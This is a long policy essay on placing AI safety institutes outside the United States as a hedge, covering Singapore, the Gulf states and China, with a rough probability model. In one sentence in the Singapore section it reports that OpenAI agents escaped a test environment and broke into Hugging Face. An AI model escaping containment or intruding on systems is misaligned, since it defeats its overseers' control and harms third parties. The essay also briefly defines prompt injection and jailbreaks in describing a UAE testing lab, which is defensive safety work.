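If AI companies could leave the US and take their best models with them, a host state might escape American control over access. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could stop them and very likely would. To escape US control, a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property. Taking its chips abroad counts as an export, and the president can restrict exports without asking Congress. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act also allows the president to freeze assets and block transactions with foreigners in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. People who break either set of rules can go to prison.

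A frontier company also could not leave unnoticed, because it would need to move millions of chips, and smugglers often move only a few thousand at a time. Its leaders could abandon the chips and start again elsewhere, but the US government could press chipmakers and international banks to refuse them service, and they would probably fall behind the frontier. The Trump administration has been fairly relaxed about chip exports, but Redwood Research argues that a company's departure is different. Exports earn money for American companies and a later government can restrict them again, it says, whereas it would be very hard to bring back a company that had left.

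The June order supports the legal half of this argument, since the executive cut off foreign access in one evening without Congress. It is still a prediction that a president would go as far to stop a company from leaving, though a fairly safe one after the Pentagon dispute.

Much less of the argument applies to non-profits and independent evaluators, the outside groups that test models for dangerous abilities. They have few chips and no frontier models to take with them. Redwood Research accepts that individuals could probably leave with their private money, and most of the value of a thirty-person research group is in its people. Their departure would attract little press coverage. A determined administration could still block their grants under the emergency powers law, but it would have much less reason to.

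Evaluators do not automatically keep their access to American models and chips when they move abroad. In June the licence requirement applied everywhere outside the United States, so an American researcher needed a licence in Singapore but not in San Francisco. The chip exception for Singapore also depends on having an American headquarters. A group that moves its headquarters to escape American politics therefore loses the legal position that makes American models and chips easier to get, but keeping its headquarters in the United States leaves it exposed to political shocks there. This trade-off is much smaller for groups that work on open-weight models, theory or published test methods.

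### Other democracies as the hedge

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, wants liberal democracies to provide the hedge. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, written just after the Pentagon moved against Anthropic, he rejects relocating the whole company to Europe. Anthropic was about to gain around a million chips at a single American project, while Europe's public network of AI supercomputers had roughly 57,000 in total. If it relocated, Anthropic would also give up the American capital markets its spending depends on, and the US government could punish the attempt.

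Leicht proposes that allied democracies persuade American developers to place a sizeable minority of their computing power, business and government cooperation abroad, one step at a time. Canada and Europe would go first, ideally with the UK in a leading role. They could offer long government contracts, investment from pension funds, quick permits for data centres and copyright rules as liberal as America's. They would stay in close contact with the US government, which could limit what technology left the US.

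The plan concerns developers, but it would also help safety institutes with the problem that became clear in June. Leicht argues that a government hosting a data centre can stop it from running if the developer breaks a promise of access. An institute in Ottawa or Paris could use that leverage to keep its access to models, without the political controls and doubts about legitimacy that come with an autocratic host.

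Supporters of non-democratic hosts can reply that these are the governments whose priorities shifted together in 2025. The June order cut off allied democracies along with everyone else. Data centres in Canada would have helped only if the Canadian government had been willing to use them against the United States, a close ally, and a plan that needs US consent offers little protection against US policy. The Gulf states can also adopt the idea, since they are already building large data centres with American partners.

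The June order hurt the rival hosts just as much, which weakens that reply. The choice depends on how closely other democracies follow the United States on matters they control, such as budgets and the remits of their institutes. In the worked example, a weaker correlation between the two Western sites was enough to put the second one ahead of the host. The British institute's survival supports Leicht's side, but it is evidence from one institute over less than two years.

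### What is known about ρ for each candidate

A correlation is hard to judge directly, so it may be easier to ask how often the event that destroys American safety capacity would also destroy the host's. This calculation keeps the failure chances at 0.30 for the Western site and 0.45 for the host, and assumes that the only link between them is a shared shock that always closes both. If that shock accounts for a third of the Western site's failures, ρ is about 0.19 and the host is still the better second site. If it accounts for about 58 per cent of them, the host is no better than a second Western site whose correlation with the first is 0.6.

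In Singapore, independence from Western politics depends on the type of safety work. An institute there that tests American models before release would have to stop whenever Washington closed foreign access, so its correlation with American capacity could easily be too high for it to be a useful hedge. One that studied open-weight models or ran scientific meetings would be much less affected. Singapore is also exposed to Chinese pressure. Manus AI, a company founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and sold itself to Meta, but Beijing ordered the sale undone, as Ang (2026) recounts in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*. Pressure from Beijing adds mainly to host risk, except in a crisis between the two powers, when Singapore could come under pressure from both.

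In the Gulf, it is uncertain even whether ρ is positive or negative. The UAE depends heavily on American technology, and the two Emirati AI companies on Washington's approved list must become American companies by April 2027 or apply again to stay on it. Yet the administration that narrowed the American centre's work has been generous in giving the Gulf access to chips. The Gulf governments also have much the same commercial reasons as Washington to put growth ahead of caution. It is not known how they would treat a safety institute whose findings threatened their investments.

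China is arguably the state least dependent on the West for models and money, because Chinese companies build their own models and no Western donor has to pay for the testing. The June order did not apply to Chinese models and may have won them customers. Rivalry with the United States is the main reason to expect some correlation with Western politics, and a war would probably end most cooperation at both sites. Nobody yet knows whether, when Washington loosens its policy, Beijing usually does the same or sets itself apart, and American policy has changed direction too few times since 2025 to tell.

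## Singapore as a host

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, made an early case for putting AI safety work in Singapore in "AI risk hub in Singapore?", posted on the discussion site LessWrong on 29 October 2020 (GreaterWrong, 2020). The post was mostly about coverage and bridge-building. Kokotajlo wanted Asian governments and researchers to take AI risk seriously sooner, and touched on Western politics only by noting that the US and the UK might tighten their immigration rules.

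### The hub proposed in 2020

Singapore had an educated, English-speaking population and a government that both Washington and Beijing respected. It had hosted talks between the United States and North Korea, and thousands of Chinese officials visited to study how it was run. Kokotajlo also thought its government unusually rational. Once convinced that AI was dangerous, it could say so publicly, lead treaty talks, pay for research or even build advanced AI. Kokotajlo suggested that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, move there to attract others.

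In the post, Kokotajlo estimated how much a hub would reduce the risk in three scenarios. He gave a 20 per cent chance that transformative AI would arise mainly in Asia, in which case a hub would cut the risk by 30 per cent. He gave a 40 per cent chance that it would arise elsewhere but Asian awareness would still be needed, in which case the cut would be 20 per cent. In the remaining 40 per cent of cases, the cut would be 5 per cent. The weighted average is 6 + 8 + 2 = 16 per cent. This reduction is relative, so a 50 per cent risk would fall to 42 per cent. Kokotajlo had very little confidence in any of these guesses.

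One reader asked whether China would be a better place, since more AI research happens there. Kokotajlo agreed that a Chinese hub would probably be worth more but expected a Singaporean one to be easier to start. Another reader pointed out that a hub might make Asian developers more cautious and so change the odds of the three futures, which the estimate treats as fixed. A third thought that Singapore's law against sex between men would put off some of the people a hub needed. Parliament voted to repeal that law in November 2022. About five years after the post, Kokotajlo called the estimate too simple and probably too optimistic. He still thought that if MIRI had moved in 2020, Singapore might have had something like the UK's institute by 2023.

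Much of what Kokotajlo hoped the government would do has happened. Singapore has an AI safety institute, it pays for research, and in September 2026 its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called loss of control "a very real risk", according to IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026). However, MIRI stayed in California, and Singapore has not tried to build a frontier model. The government set up its institute in 2024, two years before the American safety group FAR.AI opened an office there, so it seems to have needed little of the persuading that Kokotajlo expected a hub to do. That makes Singapore a friendlier host than anyone could have known in 2020, but outside money may change less there.

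### The institute and its tests

Singapore's government gave the title of AI Safety Institute to an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The centre does the technical work with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency that sets baseline policy and represents the institute abroad. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* page lists a S$50 million grant to the centre from October 2022. The grant began a year before any country had an AI safety institute, so it covers much besides AI safety, such as technology that lets businesses share data. The page gives no headcount or separate budget for the institute and mentions no power to inspect a developer or delay a model.

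Singapore specialises in testing AI models in languages other than English. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Malay, a test written in English will miss the problem. Singapore worked with Japan's institute to translate safety tests into other languages, and with Canada's to check whether an AI model that grades other models' answers does so consistently across languages. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* reports that Singapore also helped to lead the testing work of the international network of AI safety institutes. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

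The institute published some results alongside *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). In a joint test with South Korea, AI agents carried out 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service and office work while testers watched for leaks of sensitive data. Some agents completed a task correctly but mishandled the data, so a test that checks only task completion would pass them. In a separate exercise, participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tried to make AI applications leak data in English and regional languages. The applications' security was inconsistent, and inadequate in several languages.

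These findings are useful, and Western institutes might well not have produced them. But a hedge has to replace what the West would lose, and so far the Singapore institute's work overlaps little with that of Western institutes. Its other main subject is AI's effect on people and society, including emotional dependence on chatbots. It doesn't list biological weapons or large cyber-attacks among its areas of work, and its closest work to loss of control is its study of how agents pursue goals. If the American and British institutes closed, Singapore's would have to learn much of their work from the beginning.

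### Meetings and a foreign branch

Singapore has had more influence as a meeting place. In April 2025 more than a hundred researchers met there and agreed on a list of research priorities, the first Singapore Consensus. They came from American companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, from Chinese institutions including Tsinghua University, and from several governments' safety institutes. They divided the priorities into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The list is not binding, but it shows that American and Chinese researchers could agree on what to study just two months after the Paris summit. At a session described in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, Eileen Donahoe cited the list as an example of what countries that do not control frontier AI can contribute.

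These meetings would probably survive another American shock, but they would be less useful if American researchers could not travel or their employers told them to stay away.

FAR.AI, a non-profit founded in 2022 that does technical AI safety research, opened its first office outside the United States in Singapore in July 2026. *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes its projects with Singaporean bodies. FAR.AI is working with IMDA to test how persuasive chatbots are and how they might affect vulnerable users. It has also worked with the Cyber Security Agency on the security of AI agents, and it has research ties with the National University of Singapore. FAR.AI also leads research for the European Commission on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. That research is closer to what the Singaporean institute lacks, but FAR.AI has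 not announced that any of it will move to Singapore.

FAR.AI's Singapore office supplements its American one but, as a foreign branch, still depends on the head office. FAR.AI has not published a headcount for it.

### Access to American models

On 12 June 2026, the day the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models, IMDA signed an agreement with Microsoft about access to frontier models. The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026) links the agreement to worries about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find unknown software flaws and write attacks to exploit them. Microsoft and IMDA will develop tests together and exchange information. TechNode Global reports that they will also explore a framework for trusted access to frontier models, with the safety institute taking part. Agreeing to explore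 a framework does not give Singapore the models, and Microsoft is an American company that would need the same licence as Anthropic.

Kenneth Tiong, a member of parliament, asked the government how it would secure access against further American restrictions. In its written reply of 7 July, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) accepted that export controls and geopolitics would continue to shape access, and advised making the most of the models still available. It planned to spread its risk by dealing with several providers. The ministry argued that most users do not need frontier models, and named advanced research and cybersecurity as exceptions. This advice is sensible for a bank or a hospital, but safety testing falls largely within the exceptions because the dangers of the newest models are not yet known.

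Anthropic opened a Singapore office in October and signed its own agreement with the ministry. *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) says the agreement covers technical exchanges on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response. It has no sum of money attached. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) reports that Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased models, though organisations there can apply to Anthropic's cyber verification programme, as organisations elsewhere can. The 12 local jobs on Anthropic's website at the time were in areas such as sales, marketing, recruitment and finance.

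Legal powers would be of limited help to Singapore. The European Union's AI Office can demand documents and request access to frontier models by law, but Constantin notes that it has struggled to get what it asks for, including access to Mythos. With a similar law, a city of six million would hardly do better than a market of 450 million. Constantin adds that it is still unclear what outside evaluators may publish even when they have access, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought control over this.

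Other countries have signed similar agreements. In March, Anthropic promised to share findings with Australia's AI Safety Institute (Anthropic, 2026, *Australian government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety and research*). So Singapore's political system has not led to better terms than a democracy gets.

### Did Singapore's line move with Washington's?

Singapore took part in the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain in November 2023. A year later its digital minister, Josephine Teo, signed a safety agreement with Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *New Singapore-UK Agreement to strengthen global AI safety and governance* (2024) links the agreement to commitments that both countries made at the summit. Teo signed a similar arrangement with the European Commission, according to GovInsider's *Singapore, EU set up framework for collaboration to enhance AI safety*.

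Three months later, Kyle's department renamed its institute, but Singapore kept the name of its own. Singapore also signed the Paris summit statement that the United States and Britain had refused to sign, and presented a joint testing report with Japan and a trial that paired companies using AI with outside testers. The first Singapore Consensus followed that spring. In January 2026 the government promised more than S$1 billion for public AI research up to 2030, with responsible AI among its priorities (The Nation, *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research*, 2026). Over the same period, the American testing centre narrowed its work and then lost its director.

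The earlier probability model gives a rough estimate of how much this should change anyone's mind. With the failure chances used there, a host survives a Western failure 47 per cent of the time if the correlation is 0.1, but only 17 per cent of the time if it is 0.5. Someone who initially thought those two correlations equally likely, and who counts the American decline as a failure, should raise the probability of the lower one from 50 to about 74 per cent after seeing Singapore carry on.

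The Japanese, Canadian and South Korean institutes that run tests with Singapore's have also survived, and Australia, a close American ally, had its own institute by March 2026. The events of 2025 are therefore evidence for placing a second site almost anywhere outside the United States, and give Singapore no particular advantage over these four democracies.

Singapore's policy may also have survived because the government has relied on testing, guidance and voluntary agreements, which cost companies little and give them little reason to lobby for repeal. Nobody has seen how the government would treat an institute that tried to delay an important company's product.

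The government's language became stronger in 2026. In September Prime Minister Lawrence Wong wrote that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight" (quoted in AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control*, 2026). By then, as Koh recounts, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the software platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic's chief executive was calling for slower development. Singapore was reacting to the same events as everyone else, but such a shared reaction weakens a hedge only when it makes governments less cautious.

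### What Singapore wants from AI

Singapore builds no frontier models and wants to profit from those built elsewhere. Tan Kiat How, a junior digital minister, told a forum on China in September 2026 that Singapore aims to excel at turning AI's abilities into economic and social value. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) reports that Tan also saw room for countries with different rules to agree on evaluation and incident reporting. OpenAI has committed more than S$300 million to Singapore, including an applied AI laboratory, according to MDDI's *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore*. The state's investment agency publicised both that laboratory and FAR.AI's announcement, so it seems to welcome safety research partly as another industry to attract.

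Constantin cites reporting from July that OpenAI and Google were selling advanced AI to the Singapore-registered arms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, whose parent companies are on a Pentagon list. American export rules did not forbid these sales, but Anthropic bars such firms from its frontier models and has pressed Washington for wider controls. If Washington adopted them, a safety institute in Singapore could lose access because of sales it had no part in. Beijing can also apply pressure, as it did when it ordered the reversal of Manus AI's sale.

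The government also has a stake in one of the companies whose models it wants to test. Koh reports that GIC, its sovereign wealth fund, first invested in Anthropic in September 2025 and led a US$30 billion funding round the following February. Bad test results could reduce the value of that stake. The investment may make Anthropic more willing to listen to officials, but it did not secure them early access.

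These interests still give Singapore good reasons to care about safety. A small state cannot protect itself from a dangerous model built in California or Hangzhou, so it needs rules that bind larger countries. Singapore has experience negotiating such rules. Asia News Network's *Weakening of UN would be dire for small states like Singapore* mentions a Singaporean diplomat who presided over the High Seas Treaty talks and another who chaired the UN's cyber-security group.

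Balakrishnan took this approach to AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. The minister suggested a convention that, like the UN's climate convention, would set out principles and create shared institutions (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He also suggested a body that would do for AI some of what the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. That week Singapore joined more than 20 countries and the EU in calling for binding government oversight of frontier models. Wong went further in October and asked for an independent global watchdog that could audit AI systems and gradually tighten its requirements (Zaidi, 2026, *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*).

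A smaller proposal may produce results sooner. On 28 October, at a leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland, Wong proposed a trial in which countries would share what they learn from serious AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). The trial would cover near misses as well as failures, and would begin with common categories and a secure way to file reports. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) adds that taking part would be voluntary and that there is no timetable. An incident archive in Singapore could outlast a political change in Washington, but new reports might stop coming because American companies have much of the information and could stop sending it.

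The government does not want AI development to stop. Balakrishnan told the UN that it was too late for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. A group that campaigns for a pause would therefore be opposing its host's position, but a group that tests models would not.

### Few people and few checks

Singapore's AI safety community is small. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Meet-Up Singapore*, an invitation to the training organisation's first community event there, lists 67 sign-ups, and the event was open to people who were merely curious. The Digital Trust Centre aims to train 100 researchers and developers, but in digital trust generally rather than AI safety specifically. Kenna and Berche estimate that a viable computer science group has 6 to 25 people, which suggests that Singapore could support a few good teams. They would probably recruit from one another,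 and a foreign branch that hired ten of the best local researchers might weaken the national institute. The government's research funding is partly meant to increase the supply of researchers, from school pupils to professors, but this will take years.

Long rule by one party helps to explain why policy has been steady. Kokotajlo praised Singapore in 2020 partly because it was run by Lee Kuan Yew's son, Lee Hsien Loong. Lee handed over to Wong in May 2024, and the government's support for AI safety continued and then grew. The handover tested whether the policy depended on one leader, although Wong came from the same party and had served in Lee's cabinet. A less friendly successor remains possible, and voters would have little chance of removing one.

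Little inside the government would stop such a leader either. IMDA, the agency responsible for the institute, also develops the digital economy, so it promotes the AI companies whose products the institute checks for faults. The British and American institutes also have close ties to business ministries, but hostile legislators, courts and newspapers can challenge a minister who suppresses a report. Those checks are weaker in Singapore, and a law against foreign interference gives the government extra powers over groups with foreign funding. Tiong could submit a parliamentary question about frontier access, but had no majority to act on the answer.

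## The Gulf states as hosts

The Gulf states have far more money, energy and computing power than Singapore, but much less AI safety work. The UAE has gone furthest in both computing and safety work. Facilities in the Gulf are also exposed to war. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit American-owned data centres in the UAE and Bahrain.

### Money, energy and chips

Donald Trump and the UAE's president announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The Emirati company G42 is leading construction with American partners including OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the campus at full capacity could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimates that the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, will cost about $37.9 billion. It should have the computing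 power of about two million H100s, an Nvidia chip analysts use as a unit of computing power.

Saudi Arabia has similar ambitions. Humain, backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, plans more than 6 gigawatts of data centre capacity and is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *Gulf data centre projects press ahead despite the risks of war* (2026).

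Abu Dhabi also has the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and the Technology Innovation Institute, a state laboratory that publishes the open-weight Falcon models. A safety group could recruit from both and study Falcon without an American company's permission.

Safety testing needs only a tiny share of the hardware at a site like Stargate UAE. A team using the equivalent of 1,000 H100s would take up 0.4 per cent of the site's first 200 megawatts. That share would cost about $30 million, based on Epoch AI's estimate for the stage, and Western donors could fund the same capacity at home. The Gulf's computing power would matter more to researchers who want to train large models.

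### A proposed institute and a new laboratory

In July 2025 the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government (MBRSG), a policy school in Dubai, called for an Emirati AI safety institute. MBRSG's *A Strategic AI Safety Imperative* (2025) argues that the UAE had made great progress in building and using AI but had not become a leader in AI security. The institute would do security research, develop ways to verify how others build AI, and coordinate with other governments. MBRSG thought it could succeed because the UAE had cybersecurity skills, sovereign wealth and the trust of competing AI powers. It also thought the institute would help the country meet the security obligations in the American chip deal. Seventeen months later, there is no public sign that the government has founded it. The UAE can afford the campus, so it could also afford an institute, and the obstacle is probably a lack of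 interest.

In 2026 the UAE government's Cyber Security Council, the American company Cisco and the software firm Open Innovation AI launched the National AI Test and Validation Lab in Abu Dhabi. Digital Watch's *UAE launches national AI security lab for certification and cyber resilience* reports that the lab will test models, applications and AI agents before ministries and companies use them. Testers will look for problems including prompt injection (instructions an attacker hides in text that a model reads), jailbreaks (which get a model to ignore its safeguards), data leaks, weak points in the supply chain and bad behaviour by agents. Systems that pass will receive a national certification mark.

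The lab provides coverage that the UAE needs, because the country is putting AI into hospitals, banks and power stations, but it is weaker as a hedge. Digital Watch's list of the lab's tests does not include one for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The authorities also expect the lab to examine tens of thousands of agents a year. Even 20,000 would be about 55 a day, so most of the work has to be automated, whereas looking for unknown dangers in one frontier model takes skilled people much longer.

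The lab runs on Cisco equipment and Nvidia chips. It measures systems partly against a risk framework from the US standards agency, but it can keep using the current version if Washington changes the framework.

Saudi Arabia and Qatar appear to have no national AI safety institute. The Saudi data and AI authority publishes ethics principles, and Riyadh hosts an AI research and ethics centre under UNESCO, but neither body is known for testing frontier models. No Gulf state was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, to which Singapore belongs. However, two Emirati developers, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, signed the voluntary safety commitments that leading AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit.

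### What Washington licenses

After years of Emirati lobbying, the Trump administration gave the UAE the same access to the best AI chips as European countries, according to the Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). The July 2026 licence exemption does not cover Saudi companies.

In return, the UAE promised strict measures against diversion (chips, or access to them, reaching a forbidden user) and tighter checks on who rents computing power at the campus. That computing power is reserved for large American cloud companies and approved providers, under the terms in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to a Reuters article published by The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center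 plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

An Emirati safety institute that used the campus would therefore be a customer of an American company or of a provider on the approved list. If American policy turned against the institute, the chips already in the country would keep working. Washington could refuse to supply new ones, which would harm the institute gradually as the old ones aged, or order American operators to drop it as a customer, which could take effect in a day. The institute would be safer from such an order if it owned a small stock of chips, bought through the exempt Emirati government.

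American politics could also reduce the Gulf's safety capacity at a time when the West does not need a hedge. In late 2023, Joe Biden's administration tightened controls on chip exports to the region while setting up the American AI safety institute. If a later president did both again, the Gulf would lose capacity as the West regained it.

### The strikes and what they destroyed

The war began in late February 2026 with American and Israeli air strikes on Iran. Before dawn on 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE, starting fires and knocking out banking apps, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026). Drones also damaged AWS sites in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map purportedly showing the site of Stargate UAE.

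Cloud companies divide each region into separate sites called availability zones, so a customer who keeps copies in two zones can lose one without losing the data. This protection depends on the zones rarely failing together. *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the strikes damaged several zones in Bahrain at once, more than AWS had designed its services to withstand. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) says that most customers had already recovered in other regions, from backups or from data they could still reach. AWS is replacing the damaged equipment but has not said when it will finish.

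Like those customers, a safety institute in the Gulf could keep copies of its software, test results and records on another continent at very little cost.

The UAE is also changing the campus. Reuters' sources expected the first gigawatt to go ahead on its original site with extra protection, and the other four to be spread across a network of data centres around the country. Officials were considering air defences and underground halls, and might put the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. Epoch AI still expected the first 200 megawatts to be running in December 2026, but its latest satellite image is from November 2025, before the war.

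It is less certain who will use the campus. OpenAI was to be the first tenant and eventually take a fifth of the capacity, but by mid-September it had not signed a lease, and the Journal said the deal appeared to have stalled. OpenAI told Reuters that month that it was making good progress in the UAE. In November it signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi, including a five-year deal with a G42 subsidiary to bring OpenAI's models to Emirati government, businesses and schools (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). OpenAI clearly wants Emirati customers, but it can serve them with far less than a gigawatt.

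The probability model gives a rough limit on the war risk a hedge can bear. In the worked example, the host kept its lead until its chance of failing rose from 45 to about 65 per cent. If war is a separate, additional danger with a chance w of closing the site within four years, the host's total chance of failing is 1 − 0.55 × (1 − w), which reaches 65 per cent when w is about 36 per cent. Even after 2026, a 36 per cent chance of war closing the site seems high for a small office with good backups.

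But this assumes that the correlation with Western failures stays at 0.1. The United States helped to start this war, and if presidents who go to war with Iran are also more likely to cut safety work at home, the correlation is higher. At 0.3, the host loses its lead once w passes about 7 per cent.

### Why the data centres drew fire

Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed the strikes and gave Amazon's support for the US military as the reason. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine of the Quincy Institute, which favours American military restraint, argues that the chip deals helped make the data centres targets. Washington made G42 and Humain give up equipment from the Chinese company Huawei before it approved their chips, and this visibly aligned the two companies with the United States. American forces then used commercial AI to make intelligence assessments and identify targets in the war, including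 Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS. Iran published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, and G42 was one of two non-American companies on it.

The Guards' statement supports the claim of a military motive, and G42's place on the list is hard to explain without its American ties. Claude runs on AWS, but that does not show it ran in the buildings Iran hit. Iran was also firing at Gulf states because they host American forces, so a Gulf state with an American base and no American chips would probably have come under attack too. Stargate UAE faces both risks, since it will house American chips and is being built near Al Dhafra Air Base, where US troops are stationed.

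A safety office with a few dozen staff is an unlikely target, but attacks on its neighbours or suppliers would be a greater danger. The chip deal steers large-scale computing towards data centres that American companies run or use, and Iran threatened those data centres. The office could rent computing power in another region instead, but it would then make no use of the Gulf's largest asset.

### Moving people out

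A testing team is much easier to save than a data centre. Twenty researchers can leave within days if the airports are open, and most of their tests will run on rented computers anywhere. Some work is harder to move because a developer may allow outsiders to examine an unreleased model only in one secure building. A team that has to leave that building loses access to the model.

A team that flies home to London or San Francisco to escape drones can keep working, but it is exposed to Western politics again and no longer serves as a hedge. To stay safe and remain a hedge, the team would need a fallback in a third place, such as Singapore, with visas and a legal identity arranged in advance.

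The war may do more lasting harm to recruitment. Emirati state-backed companies took steps to protect their workers and kept building, according to Al-Eqtisadiah, but a researcher with children and offers from other cities may go elsewhere. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat, told Reuters that the conflict was an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states that had marketed themselves as safe havens. Foreign academics have reason to worry about detention as well as drones, since the UAE detained a visiting British researcher in 2018.

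### The case for the Gulf

The war damaged buildings but does not seem to have changed Emirati policy. Construction continued, and in October the UAE's ambassador to Washington called the partnership with the United States "stronger and more determined than ever" (Combs, *UAE is powering along with US technology co-operation, Yousef Al Otaiba says*, 2026). Omar Al Olama has been the country's AI minister since 2017. The government kept to its AI plans under missile fire, so it might also keep to a safety programme if it wanted one.

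Gulf money also doesn't depend on Western legislatures or donors. An institute costing $50 million a year could run for twenty years on $1 billion, less than 3 per cent of the estimated cost of Stargate UAE. If the government paid the whole sum into an endowment at the start, a later fall in the oil price or a change of ruler would do less damage. Sovereign funds in the region already invest in the AI companies whose models the institute would test, so it would need rules to protect its findings from their influence.

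The claim that the UAE can work with both Washington and Beijing is weaker than it was. MBRSG counted the trust of rival AI powers among the country's main advantages, but the UAE gave up AI ties with China to get American chips. In November 2026 it joined the United States, Israel, Japan, Britain and others in the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). China did not sign, but Qatar and Singapore did, so signing does not set the UAE apart from the other candidates. It also does not stop a country from hosting talks. In October, Al Olama urged the major powers to agree on rules for AI in weapons (Christou, 2026, *'Minimise catastrophes'*). Chinese researchers could still come to Abu Dhabi for a meeting, but a joint laboratory with them would be hard to reconcile with the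 chip deal.

G42 has shown interest in open-weight models. It joined Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026, and its chief executive, Peng Xiao, called open frontier models "essential" (Combs, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*, 2026). An Emirati institute could keep testing open-weight models even under an order like the one of June 2026.

The Gulf states could also pay for safety work without hosting it. A team in Singapore or Ottawa with an Emirati endowment would keep that funding through a budget cut in Washington and would be out of range of Iranian drones. The funder would still have influence over what the team studied. No Gulf government has yet offered to fund safety work abroad in this way.

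## China as a host

Foreign groups have almost no way to build their own AI safety capacity in China. They can support or work with existing Chinese institutions, which mostly study Chinese models. For the West, the main value of this work is therefore that it covers Chinese models. It hedges against a loss of safety capacity in the West only if people outside China can get the results and use them.

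### What outsiders can do there

A foreign branch is the least realistic form of placement. Chinese law puts foreign non-profits under police supervision, and American law is also an obstacle. In March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a leading state-backed research centre, on its Entity List. The listing bars anyone under US jurisdiction from trading with BAAI or sending it technology. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that researchers may still talk to BAAI, but the limits are unclear for a technical subject like AI, so cautious groups will probably stay away.

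Other governments have been freer to work with Chinese organisations. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and that the British AI safety institute has approached Chinese organisations. A private donor's most obvious partner would be Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that convenes discussions on AI safety. Kwan Yee Ng, who works there, helped write the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that grew out of Britain's 2023 summit.

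Publishing useful work in the West may achieve more than any of this. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed developer and research centre, ran safety tests with Inspect, the British institute's evaluation software. Western arguments also reach Chinese readers. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* tracked four American essays on advanced AI and found that all were freely accessible in mainland China. Two of them, "AI 2027" and "The Adolescence of Technology", probably had more than a million readers. State media and think tanks showed less interest than financial and technology outlets.

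### A network without a payroll

Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris summit. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. The Chinese name puts development before safety and uses the word for "network", which describes the body better than "association". Its members include Tsinghua University, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and two bodies linked to the industry ministry.

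Some leading figures in Chinese AI have long worried that the technology could cause a catastrophe. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of computing's Turing Award, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, co-wrote a paper in *Science* on losing control of AI.

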